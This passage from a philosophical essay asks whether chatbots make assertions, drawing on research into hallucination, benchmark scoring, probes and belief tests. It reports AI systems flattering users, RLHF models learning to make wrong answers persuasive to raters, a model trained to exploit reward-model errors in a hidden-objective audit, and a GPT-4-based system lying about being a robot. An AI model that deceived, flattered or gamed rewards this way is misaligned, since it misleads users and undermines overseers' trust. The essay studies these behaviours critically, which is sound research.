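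A second result predicts that a pre-trained model's error rate on questions about arbitrary facts will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model is expected to get at least about 20 per cent of questions about birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed by counting the things that appeared in it only once. For example, a naturalist who has seen most of her butterfly species only once can be fairly sure she has missed many others.

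A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict ordinary text very badly. So successful pre-training produces the invented birthdays. This supports Butlin and Viebahn's view that the outputs of a purely pre-trained model lack descriptive functions.

The theorem itself, however, has little to do with truth, since its "errors" can be any set of plausible strings that do not occur in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) makes a similar point about the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, which has no semantic notion of truth and treats a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one about an obscure goalkeeper, but not when it repeats an article's mistake. The mathematics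 applies to falsehood only if we also assume that the training text is true.

### Why a guess pays

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing right, its average score for guessing is:

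0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

A blank scores 0, so it pays to guess, and it would still pay if the chance were one in 365. Now suppose that the test takes one point off for an error:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Leaving the question blank now scores better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives the one-point penalty, 0.75 gives three points (the paper has two, which seems to be a slip), and 0.9 gives nine.

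"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates what such scoring hides by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the two scoring rules to the paper's figures, per 100 questions.

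| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 22 | 24 |
| Score with one point off for each error | −4 | −51 |

If only right answers count, the older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it was wrong almost three times as often. When the models did answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46 per cent of the time and o4-mini 24 per cent. With one point deducted for each error, a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten both, although this comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told about the penalty.

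These figures show that two models can differ greatly in how readily they answer, but not that scoring caused the difference, since the models differed in other ways too. Kalai and colleagues prove which answer earns the higher expected score, but they do not train two copies of a model under different penalties and compare them. OpenAI also concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They can do so indirectly if developers use similar scores in fine-tuning or choose which version to release by leaderboard rank. The second route is like customers choosing between two versions of a chatbot, except that developers make the choice using benchmark results.

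Even if these scores have shaped a model, its wrong guesses haven't necessarily performed their function. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a wrong date earns nothing, just as the frog gains nothing from inedible specks, so it can still be a failure. But the scoring doesn't favour declining to answer over guessing. It gives the model's answers the function of being true as often as possible, while each of the candidate norms of assertion forbids some answers altogether. A student who guesses on every exam question she can't answer may be doing just what the exam rewards, but if she gave directions to strangers in this way, she would break all of those norms whenever she had no idea of the route.

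Penalising errors brings the reward closer to a norm of assertion. With a threshold of 0.9, answering improves the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right, which resembles the justification norm. It doesn't resemble the knowledge norm, because in the lottery case this scoring favours flatly telling the ticket-holder that she has lost, even though the speaker doesn't know that.

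### Approval and flattery

A human rater may prefer an answer that agrees with her over one that is right. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied how often such preferences get into training. They tested five chatbots and found all of them sycophantic across several kinds of task. For example, a chatbot might abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, or praise an argument more warmly after the user said he liked it.

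They then looked for a cause in fine-tuning data. In a large dataset where people chose between pairs of answers, they were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. When the researchers wrote persuasive answers that endorsed a user's misconception, both people and the programs that predict people's ratings sometimes rated them above correct ones. In some cases, picking answers by such a program's score also favored agreement with the user over truth.

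So some of the raters' errors are systematic, which weakens the argument that truth explains their approval better than any mistake does. But Sharma and colleagues do not show that raters usually prefer agreement to truth. Kalai and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning on human feedback led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, as one would expect if raters mostly recognised these as false.

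Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closer to separating being true from seeming true. They fine-tuned models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using rewards that stood in for human approval, and had people check the answers within a few minutes. The models answered questions about a long passage and solved programming problems. Fine-tuning made them better at convincing the checkers, but not at getting the answers right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on the passages and 18 per cent on the programs.

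In this experiment, fine-tuning made wrong answers more persuasive without increasing the number of right ones. That would be odd if it had favoured answers only for being true, so the less flattering description of the function is the better one here. But the experimenters chose hard questions and short time limits. Raters with more time and access to reference works would reward something closer to the truth.

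OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the problem arose in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later.

According to the account, OpenAI's training rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users, among other things. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's earlier explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

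Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the new version seemed popular in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

On a design theory, the flattery was a failure, since the Model Spec discouraged it. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the episode as an example of the gap between what developers specify and what their models do. An etiological theorist who looks only at the rewards will say that the flattery had a function if the thumbs-up button strengthened flattering answers because users enjoyed them. On Graham's definition, this is doubtful if the system includes the users, since urging them to act rashly was probably bad for many of them.

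It is not certain which reward was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Part of the history was untraceable even though the company had the complete record.

The withdrawal is also part of the history. It replaced one version with an earlier one, partly because the newer one was too flattering, and so it selected against flattery between whole models. Such selection may not be reliable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its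 answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

This result counts against the hope that commercial success will give chatbots' answers the function of being true, because customers can prefer the product that serves them worse. But the experiments were about advice on quarrels, and users rarely find out whether such advice was good. They would soon abandon a chatbot that gave them wrong train times to please them.

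OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Such a retirement shows very little about functions, since companies also replace models that work well.

### Training for factual correctness

Butlin and Viebahn thought that fine-tuning for correctness might give a chatbot's answers descriptive functions. Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this kind of fine-tuning without human raters in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a model write several answers to the same request, such as one for a short biography. A program scored the factual claims in each answer, and the researchers then trained the model to make better-scoring answers more likely.

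The experiments used two kinds of score. The first checked the claims against Wikipedia. The second, which used no outside source, turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question many times, and measured how consistent the answers were. A claimed birth year of 1912 would score well if the model nearly always answered "1912", and badly if its answers were scattered over the decade.

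Training on either score made the model more accurate on topics it had not seen during this training. Its rate of factual errors was 58 per cent lower in biographies and 40 per cent lower in answers to medical questions than that of the makers' own chat version of the same small Llama 2 model. Fine-tuning can therefore make answers considerably more accurate when the reward is tied to facts or to something that correlates with them.

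The function each score creates is less clear. The first rewards agreement with Wikipedia, which is groundedness rather than correctness. The second doesn't check answers against any outside source, so it would reward the false claim that one can see the Great Wall from the Moon if the model consistently gave that answer. By itself, this training seems to favour answers because the model would give them again, and their truth seems to be a by-product.

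Someone who thinks the answers' function is to be true could reply that consistency matters here only because it correlates with truth. Training text tends to be consistent about real birth years but not about invented ones, so a model's consistent answers are more often right. The researchers used the score for this reason, and would have dropped it if accuracy had not improved. This is a good argument that the answers have a design function of being true, but a weaker one about their etiological function, because training rewarded a consistent falsehood as much as an equally consistent truth.

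Kalai and colleagues report a finding by Zorik Gekhman and others that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it may at first reduce hallucinations and then increase them. A plausible explanation is that the examples also teach the model to answer questions even when it does not already have the answers. Suppose that developers add the true sentence "Mrs Ortega's dog was born on 9 May" to the examples. The model may learn the date, but it may also learn to answer questions about other people's dogs with a date, so training only on true sentences could still teach it to guess.

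So to determine an answer's function, one has to know both what was rewarded and which tendency the rewards strengthened. Developers may discover that tendency only by testing the model on questions they didn't use in training.

### A search for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could discover such a tendency without knowing how the model had been trained. They worked mainly at Anthropic. First they trained a language model to have a particular objective, which was to produce whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly. (A reward model is the program that predicts people's preferences and supplies the scores in fine-tuning.)

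They first trained the model on invented documents that described errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these supposed errors, but left the others out of this stage. The finished model also exploited the errors it had only read about.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing the objective or the training method. They had three days to investigate it for worrying behaviour and explain the cause. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer could.

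All three teams with full access discovered the objective, but the fourth team did not. Between them, the three successful teams searched the training data, studied the model's internal states and tried inputs designed to bring out odd behaviour.

This is encouraging for efforts to find out what training has favoured. The teams did not know the model's training history at the start, and three of them worked out the important part within days. The fourth team's failure fits the view that behaviour alone is a poor clue to function, since a recipe with chocolate in it looks like an ordinary recipe. But one team's failure is weak evidence, and a more skilful or luckier team might have noticed the pattern from behaviour alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, because every team had both or neither.

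The errors held back from training are the most interesting part of the design for a theory of functions. Everything the model was rewarded for fits two descriptions, "exploit the errors on this list" and "do whatever reward models like", but its behaviour on the held-back errors fits only the second. One could test a chatbot in a similar way by finding questions that played no part in its training and on which the true answer differs from the one that appears true.

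If the chatbot then gave true answers that its raters would have disliked, this would be good evidence that its training had produced a tendency towards truth. An etiological theorist would still have to decide what determines the chatbot's function. The new answers are relevant evidence if the function is whatever the strengthened tendency aims at, but not if it is whatever earned the rewards, because nobody rewarded these answers. The second option leads back to the two models with identical weights, which would pass or fail every such test together.

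Marks and colleagues had put the objective in the model themselves, so they could tell when a team of auditors had found it. A company that trains a model on several rewards at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, has no single known objective to check auditors' findings against. If one team reported that the model's answers were supposed to be true and another that they were supposed to please users, both might be describing part of what training had favoured.

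## Experiments on whether models understand what they say

Only auditors with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. Researchers studying whether models understand language have likewise examined the models' internals as well as their behaviour.

Experiments can test whether a model grasps what words mean, whether it can draw inferences from them and, on a more demanding view of understanding, whether it knows its grounds for what it says. The driver who reports a failed alternator does poorly on all of these, yet she makes an assertion. So anyone who argues that chatbots can't make assertions because they lack understanding needs evidence that chatbots do worse than she does.

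### A direction for truth

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a separate, usually much simpler program that receives some of these numbers, but not the text itself, and predicts something about the text, such as whether it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

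Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used probes on Meta's Llama 2 models. To find out where in the model to look, they first gave it some labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked whether this was true or false. Then they replaced the model's vector at one place with the vector it had there when the sentence was about Toronto, and measured how much more likely the answer "TRUE" became. The swap made a large difference at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the whole prompt, where the model was about to answer. The end of the statement is the interesting place because by then the model could have combined the city and the country into a judgment of whether the claim was true.

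The simplest way to find a direction for truth is to subtract the average vector for false statements from the average vector for true ones. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contained only two, and that the averages were (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction would then be (2, 1). To classify a new statement whose vector is (3, 1), the probe subtracts the overall average, (2, 1.5), and measures how far the remainder points in the direction of truth:

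(3 − 2) × 2 + (1 − 1.5) × 1 = 1.5

A statement counts as true if its score is positive and false if its score is negative. The logistic function converts a score of 1.5 into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, that the statement is true.

Researchers can also use the direction to change what the model does. If they add (2, 1) to the average vector for false statements, they get (3, 2), the average for true ones. If the model then answers that Chicago is in Canada, the direction has affected its answer and is more than a pattern researchers noticed. Marks and Tegmark report that such interventions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions calculated from averages affected the answers more than directions from more elaborate methods.

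### Truth and the things that go with it

A direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones might track how probable a sentence is, since "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely to occur. Marks and Tegmark tested this with the word "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model still gave "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the sentence false. Across their statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the model's probabilities was 0.85 without "not" and −0.63 with it. A probe that worked on both kinds of sentence could not be tracking probability alone.

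A single direction covered different sentences better in larger models. The smallest model grouped comparisons of numbers by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The middle-sized model separated true from false comparisons, but the direction for "larger than" was the opposite of the direction for "smaller than". In the largest model the two directions agreed. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models develop more abstract representations, possibly including one of truth. They also suggest that a model may track something between superficial features and truth, such as whether two things are closely associated. The close association between Beijing and China would go with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China".

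Earlier probes had failed on negated sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the level of chance.

Even a probe that handles "not" may track something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can test probes only on settled facts, which are also widely believed and easy to check online. Researchers could separate truth from popular belief by adding common misconceptions, such as the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. But they can't test a probe on truths that nobody knows, so it is difficult to tell whether the model tracks truth or a close substitute. The same difficulty arises when raters reward answers that seem true.

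Another objection is that the probe might work out the information itself instead of finding it in the model. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a probe for Othello-GPT that recovers the list of moves from the model's vectors and has learned the rules of the game in its own training. This probe could work out the board position even if the model had no representation of the board. Interventions are the best answer to this objection. Altering the vectors changed Othello-GPT's choice of moves, so the model itself must use the information.

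Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, explain why both kinds of evidence matter. An internal state may merely carry information, carry it in a form the system could easily use, or influence what the system does. The signals leaving the eye, for example, carry information about what a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them extensively before that information is easy to use. A simple probe shows that information is in an easily usable form, but only an intervention shows that the model uses it.

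Baker and colleagues also note that information alone can't explain error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for a cup on her right, but her visual system carries as much information about the cup as before. To say that it misrepresents the cup, we have to consider how she uses the information. The same is true of a model's vectors, which is one reason we still need an account of function after a successful probe.

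A direction for truth is evidence of some inferential competence, since the model has to handle words like "not" correctly. But it is poor evidence that the model's words are connected to the world, because a model trained on the writings of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community would have the same direction, whatever that community used "Paris" to mean.

### When a state counts as a belief

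A direction for truth might be part of how a model represents what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like:

- Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the state usually marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: the markings fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence makes no difference.
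- Uniformity: the state works in the same way for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the state helps to determine what the model produces.

A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. For example, the middle-sized Llama 2 model has opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", which counts against uniformity.

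Herrmann and Levinstein defend the criterion of accuracy as a starting point, though it may seem unfair because people have many false beliefs. Someone trying to understand a stranger's language first assumes that the stranger is right about whether it is raining, and only later works out where the stranger is mistaken. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that researchers can look for a model's false beliefs in the same way, once they have a reliable method of finding true ones.

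Coherence is easier to test, because researchers don't have to know the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. But coherence alone is too weak. A state that marked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, such as that Holmes lives in Baker Street, would also be fairly coherent.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think that a state must also be supposed to be true to count as a belief. If a man falsely imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing has gone wrong, but if he believes it, his belief is defective. They argue, much as Butlin and Viebahn do for outputs, that pre-training gives a model's internal states only the function of helping to predict text, so states that misrepresented the world but predicted the text better would be fulfilling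 their function. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness can turn some of these states into beliefs.

This makes belief depend on function, and therefore on training history. Every probe and intervention would give the same result for the two models with identical weights, one trained for accuracy and the other for approval. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, they would therefore have the same beliefs, but on Hofweber and colleagues' view perhaps only the first model would have any. This difference matters to a philosopher who thinks assertion requires the capacity for belief, though researchers who want to predict what a model will do can safely ignore it.

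### Steps that the model does not write down

More recently, researchers have looked for particular concepts inside models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For every token a model can produce, they calculated the direction that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. They then compared the model's internal vectors with these directions to list the words the model is ready to use, including words it never writes.

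The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The word "spider" was not in the prompt or the answer, but it was on the list at intermediate layers. When they replaced the component for "spider" with one for "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the answer changed to "6".

The researchers repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated step. The swap produced the appropriate new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent with each of the two larger models. They also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the first swap worked only because the component for "spider" contains a little of the component for "8". Swapping the unstated step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use the step before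 it has the answer.

In another experiment, they swapped "France" for "China" inside the model and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed all three answers to the right ones for China. A model that had only stored separate sentences about France would be unlikely to respond this way. Williams and Bayne suggest that chatbots partly understand words by handling inferences, which is more plausible if a single internal state can take part in many inferences. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

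The researchers also removed the ten most active components of this kind. The strongest version of this removal made the model get almost every two-step question wrong, but the model did about as well as before on a standard multiple-choice test and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons through unstated steps.

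The method can find only concepts named by a single token. It also lists words without showing how the model connects them, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" could produce much the same list. Anthropic was studying its own models, though Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the work changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent guide to the method, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

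Philosophers disagree about what such results show. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing before these experiments, thought there was strong evidence that models represent the world. They found the evidence that models have beliefs and desires inconclusive, because these also require stable dispositions to act. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who dismiss models as "just" predicting the next token without saying which crucial capacity they lack.

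Sambrotta thinks models lack the capacity to respond to norms as norms. Changing "spider" to "ant" shows that one state leads to another, but he would point out that this happens in any mechanism. Searle could add that the man in the room might follow a rulebook that sends him to the page for spiders before the page for the number eight, and still not know what either page is about. The experiments are stronger evidence against the weaker objection that chatbots get inferences right only by repeating sentences they have seen. In the experiments, the larger models often work out an unstated step and use it.

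### Telling belief from fact

Behavioural tests don't require access to a model's vectors. Researchers can test whether a model understands the word "believe" by checking whether it recognises that people can believe falsehoods. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1, on 13,000 questions across 13 kinds of task.

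Suppose a user writes that she believes Lyon is the capital of France, and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, even though Lyon is not the capital. On questions like this, GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time when the user's belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent of the time when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which came out later, fell from over 90 per cent for true beliefs to 14.4 per cent for false ones. Both models usually denied that the user held a false belief less often than they affirmed that she held a true one, so they were not simply answering no every time.

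The models may still know what "believe" means. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found that models averaged 80.7 per cent on questions about what other people believe and 54.4 per cent on questions about what the user believes. If the models could not tell belief from truth, they should have done equally badly on both.

Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for another explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 500 true and 500 false claims, with 18 ways of expressing an attitude to each. With "I believe", the models were on average 28 points more accurate when the claim was true. With "I vaguely remember", the gap rose to 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, with the models 14 points more accurate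 when the claim was false. One would expect this pattern if the models were often answering whether the user's attitude was correct instead of whether she had it.

The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In about 43 per cent of the cases that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the models used it mainly to check whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, they answered correctly in 25.1 per cent of these cases, compared with 75.8 per cent of the others. To test whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table gives the average accuracy on false claims, in per cent.

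| How the user expresses her attitude | Told to check the claim | No instruction | Told not to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 37.2 | 48.3 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 25.0 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 36.0 | 57.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 61.2 | 69.1 | 80.6 |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but confuse one task with the other. That is a reasonable reading, since a single instruction could hardly teach a model what "believe" means. The question is also odd, because the user already knows what she believes, and a listener might well suppose she wants to be corrected. But people who understand a question usually don't have to be told which question they are being asked, and even with the instruction, the models got about a fifth of the ordinary cases wrong.

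Nguyen and Salim also measured the models' attention to the false claim, meaning how heavily they drew on those words when answering. In nine of the ten models, this attention was significantly higher when the answer was wrong. Reducing it in one Llama model raised accuracy about users' false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent, while accuracy at identifying the claims as false fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The attention is therefore part of the mechanism behind the errors in that model, but reducing it had little effect or mixed effects in the others.

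Newer models do not reliably do better. DeepSeek R1 did much worse than the older GPT-4o. Nguyen and Salim found that the gap persisted across the models they tested, including Qwen models from 2026. They did not test the leading closed models, which may behave differently. The benchmark also covers only beliefs that users state outright. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) proposes also testing less direct expressions, such as presuppositions. For example, a user who asks when Lyon became the capital of France reveals a false belief without stating it.

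In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré suggests that models should first recognise what a user believes and then correct her if necessary. A doctor whose patient believes that antibiotics cure colds has to recognise that belief and correct it. A chatbot that can only correct the patient may give her accurate facts and still misunderstand what she said.

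### Coherence and calibration

People who understand what they say don't usually contradict it a moment later. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a contradiction is a fault only in something subject to norms of coherence. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is neither rational nor irrational. They argue that these norms apply to some language models but not others, depending partly on whether the model has states that are supposed to be true.

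One proposal is to measure how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. One could then test whether its beliefs are coherent by checking that the probabilities it gives to a claim and its negation add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when someone asks whether Paris is the capital of France, and 0.3 when someone asks whether that is false. These add up to 1.2. Small discrepancies mean little, since people's degrees of belief don't add up perfectly either, but larger ones make it hard to say what the model believes.

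Nguyen and Salim cite a 2023 study by Zhou and others in which adding expressions of certainty or doubt to a factual question changed models' accuracy by up to 80 per cent. The correct answer doesn't depend on how sure the user sounds, so a model whose answers vary in this way isn't expressing one settled view of the matter.

A failed coherence test can be hard to interpret when it relies on a probe. The probes that failed on negated sentences might have correctly detected inconsistent beliefs in the model, but more probably they detected something other than beliefs. An experimenter has to compare the probe's results with the model's answers to tell these possibilities apart.

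Calibration concerns how confident a speaker is. If she is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the claims she makes with 70 per cent confidence turn out true. Economists can encourage people to report their confidence honestly by paying them under a rule that Herrmann and Levinstein describe. Someone who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is p, she can expect to receive on average:

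1 − p + 2px − x²

A person's expected payment is greatest when the probability she reports, x, equals her actual confidence, p. If she is 70 per cent sure and reports 0.7, she expects 79 cents. If she exaggerates and reports 1, she expects only 70 cents. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, paying for accuracy doesn't work on a chatbot, which cannot receive the money and perhaps wouldn't want it. Researchers can still compare its stated confidence with how often it is right, but they cannot assume that it has any reason to report its confidence honestly.

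Good calibration would show that a model's confidence is a useful guide for its users, but not that the model knew the grounds for that confidence. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning without checking the weather. She is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues' point about rescaling gives reason to expect something similar in pre-trained models. A model can be calibrated about birthdays because of how often dates occur in its training text, without being able to explain why it is unsure about any particular birthday.

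### Stated reasons and actual causes

Williams and Bayne count it in chatbots' favour that they explain and defend their claims. An explanation counts for less if it is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a chatbot that interviews job applicants, rejects some of them because of their race and then gives respectable reasons. They cite work by Joyce Zhou and Thorsten Joachims showing how easy it is to justify a model's decisions in ways that don't match how it works.

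The reasoning a model writes down before it answers often helps it reach the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the components that carry unstated steps, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at solving maths problems directly, but did far better if it could write out its working. The written steps seem to have replaced the missing internal ones. Written reasoning can also reveal what a model conceals in its answer. Marks and Tegmark cite a test in which a system based on GPT-4 tried to get a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep robots out. It wrote privately that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told him that it had poor eyesight.

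A model's report is harder to assess when it concerns something the model has not written down. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", "soccer" was prominent among its internal components. When they replaced that component with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". So the report, unlike an invented explanation, depended on an internal state that was already there.

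But a report can depend on one internal state while the behaviour it describes depends on another. In a further experiment, the model read a passage whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place when continuing the passage, and answered "46" when asked how many characters a line contained. The researchers then replaced the components for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The model now answered "65", but still broke its lines in the same place as before when continuing the passage. The results were similar across 11 passages.

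The same thing happened with languages. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish. Its earlier, correct report that the passage was in Spanish had therefore not come from whatever made it write Spanish. Similarly, a good typist may have to imagine typing a word before she can say where the letter "r" is on the keyboard, because she types without thinking about where the keys are.

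These experiments test simple facts such as the length of a line, and it is unclear how far they apply to a chatbot's reasons for medical advice. If a chatbot tells a woman on lithium to avoid ibuprofen because it affects how her kidneys clear the drug, the model may have arrived at "avoid" without using any information about kidneys. She would be wrong to treat the explanation as a record of what happened inside the model. It can still be a good reason for the advice, and she can ask a pharmacist whether it is true. The justification norm arguably requires more, because on many views a speaker must base her claim on her grounds, not just be able to give some when asked.

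## Studies of ordinary judgement and court rulings on AI statements

Few users can check whether the reasons a chatbot gives match what happened inside the model, but users still call its answers honest or misleading. Some people have sued AI companies over false statements that chatbots made about them.

### A receptionist who lies

A liar has to assert something, so anyone who thinks a robot can lie presumably thinks it can make assertions. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people think robots can lie, using a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken knows that Mary, the manager, does her paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to see anyone then. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but replies that she is not in the hotel.

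The story had four versions. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. Mary was either in her office, which made the reply false, or out on errands without Ken knowing, which made it true by accident. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States, gave each of them one version, and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. The first two rows below give the shares he reports, and the last two follow from his regression figures.

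| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Ken lied (reply false) | 92% | 92% |
| Ken lied (reply true) | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive (reply false) | 83% | 85% |
| Ken intended to deceive (reply true) | 97% | 78% |

Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and they blamed both less when the reply happened to be true.

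Kneer slightly overstates the result in concluding that the ordinary concept of lying applied to the robot just as it did to the human. The gap between 75 and 64 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 97 and 78 per cent probably isn't. When the reply was true, people were less likely to think the robot had meant to deceive anyone.

The accidentally true reply meets the truth norm of assertion but breaks the belief norm, because Ken believed that Mary was in. Most participants still called it a lie, so they seem to have held the robot to something like the belief norm. This fits older findings about people. In 1981 Linda Coleman and Paul Kay varied whether a speaker's claim was false, whether she believed it was false, and whether she intended to deceive. Her belief that it was false had the most influence on whether people called the claim a lie, and its actual falsity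 had the least.

### From the concept to the machine

Kneer's results suggest that people's concept of lying, and so probably their concept of assertion, does not require a human speaker. This gives some support to Cappelen and Dever's view that philosophers' theories of assertion are too human-centred.

It does not follow that any real machine lies. Most readers of "Little Red Riding Hood" would agree that the wolf lies when he tells the grandmother that he is her granddaughter. Their concept of lying doesn't exclude wolves, but nobody infers that real wolves lie. Similarly, the story given to Kneer's participants told them what the robot knew and thought. Someone who wonders whether a real chatbot has lied must first decide whether it thinks anything.

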